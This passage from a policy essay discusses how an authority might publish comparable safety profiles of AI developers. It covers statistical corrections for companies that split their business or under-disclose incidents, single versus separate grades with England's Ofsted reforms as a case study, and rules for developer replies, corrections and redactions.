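Shrinkage also gives companies a new way to game their scores. A developer with 20 incidents in 10 units has an estimated rate of 22/12, or 1.83. If it splits its business equally among ten subsidiaries, each has two incidents in one unit and an estimate of 1.33. The scoring method therefore requires an identifier that links subsidiaries, so that the authority can combine their records before estimating a rate.

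### When one developer discloses more than another

The example so far assumes that every incident is on record. Suppose instead that A discloses 30% of its incidents and B discloses 90%. Each would then have had about 6.7 incidents, but A would have had them in a tenth of the exposure. A's raw rate becomes 6.7 and B's 0.67, which makes A's rate ten times B's instead of about three times.

In its estimate, the authority multiplies each company's exposure by the share of incidents that the company discloses. Company A's reports effectively cover only 0.3 units of exposure, compared with 9 for Company B's.

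| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate if both disclose everything | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Estimate if A discloses 30% and B 90% | 1.74 | 0.73 |
| Estimate if A discloses 90% and B 30% | 1.38 | 1.60 |

The last row uses the same published incidents but reverses the shares, which makes B the more dangerous company. Readers who see only the incidents and the exposure cannot tell which row is true.

The correction also leaves A's estimate too low. If A had disclosed all 6.7 incidents, its estimate would have been 8.7/3, or 2.89. Because A hid most of them, its estimate is only 1.74, even if the authority knows exactly how much A hides, since the missing reports leave less data and keep the estimate closer to the average. Developers would therefore still benefit from concealment if the authority relied on statistics alone. The profile would have to show the disclosure share as a separate result, and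 the law would have to punish the hiding of incidents separately.

Nobody knows exactly what share of its incidents a developer reports, though the overlap between its reports and outsiders' discoveries gives a rough estimate. California's reporting portal could help with this estimate because it accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). But if outsiders find ten of a developer's incidents and it had reported three of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The honest way to compare companies is to show the results for several possible shares, as the table does, and to say whether the companies' order changes.

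### One grade, several grades or none

Suppose a developer's agents cause few incidents, but the company protects its models poorly against theft. Readers would learn different things from each of the three main ways to display its record.

| Display | What readers would see | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | C | Looks the same as a company that is mediocre at everything |
| A grade for each area | Incidents: A. Security: E | Readers have to decide which area matters more |
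| Records without grades | Six incidents, two audit reports and an overdue repair | Few people will read them all |

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, gave each school one overall judgment: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In November 2022 it inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading and rated the quality of education, pupils' behavior and their personal development good. It rated leadership inadequate because of failings in how the school kept children safe, and this made the overall judgment inadequate too. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life before the report came out, and a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

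In September 2024 the government ended the overall judgment for state schools. Ofsted kept separate grades for areas such as education and leadership, and in November 2025 it introduced report cards. Each card gives a school grades in six main areas on a five-point scale, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", with a short explanation of each grade. For safeguarding children, the card records only whether the school meets the standard.

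The new cards would have described Caversham better, but an independent assessment that Ofsted commissioned found that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. The cards also contain more grades, so inspectors have more judgments to get wrong. It is too early to know whether the cards help parents choose schools better.

Separate grades make more sense for AI developers than for schools, because customers' needs differ more. A hospital may care most about how often agents make errors, while a government worried about stolen models may care most about security. The profile should also copy the safeguarding rule and show a developer's legal duty to report incidents as "met" or "not met", so that good test scores can't make up for breaking it.

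An earlier set of public profiles, *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023), covered five AI products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, without grading them. A summary table showed with a yes or no whether each of nine kinds of risk applied and whether the developer had done anything about it. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledged that yes-or-no answers give a remote risk the same weight as an immediate one. But they thought scores were worse, because without data on actual harm, a score mostly reflects its designer's opinions. They hoped a later method would apply such opinions openly. A website could do this by letting each reader set the weights and publishing no official total. Newspapers would probably calculate their own totals, but readers could see that these were the newspapers' judgments.

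### Replies, corrections and redactions

A developer should see an entry before the public does, so that it can point out errors. The review period has to be short and fixed, perhaps ten working days, so that a company can't delay bad news by arguing. If the developer still disagrees, its reply should appear beside the entry, as developers' explanations do on the health software list. The page should mark the entry as disputed but keep it visible, and someone other than the official who wrote the entry should decide the dispute.

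When the authority corrects an entry, it should keep the old version and give the reason for the change. A customer who rejected a developer because of a mistaken entry could then learn of the mistake. Corrections must also reach anyone who copied the data, such as insurers and newspapers. Giving every incident a permanent number makes this easier.

Some details should stay secret. California's yearly summary of incidents must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those grounds are reasonable but broad, and almost any embarrassing detail about a safeguard could fall under one of them. The authority, not the developer, should therefore decide what to remove, and it should keep the full text. The page could replace each removed passage with the ground for removal and the date when the authority will review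 that decision.

The review date matters because many details don't need to stay secret permanently. A description of a security flaw, for example, is of little use to attackers once the company has repaired it. But Wei and Heim note that a safety failure in an AI model may be harder to repair than a conventional security flaw. A rule that kept details secret "until fixed" could therefore keep them secret forever, so the authority would have to reassess the danger to the public at each review.

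The developer's name, the month of the incident, its severity and whether the developer has fixed the cause should always be public. An attacker learns little from these fields, and a customer would learn almost nothing from an entry without them. The page should also label each blank field "none found", "not known", "not required" or "withheld", because an empty box could mean any of these.
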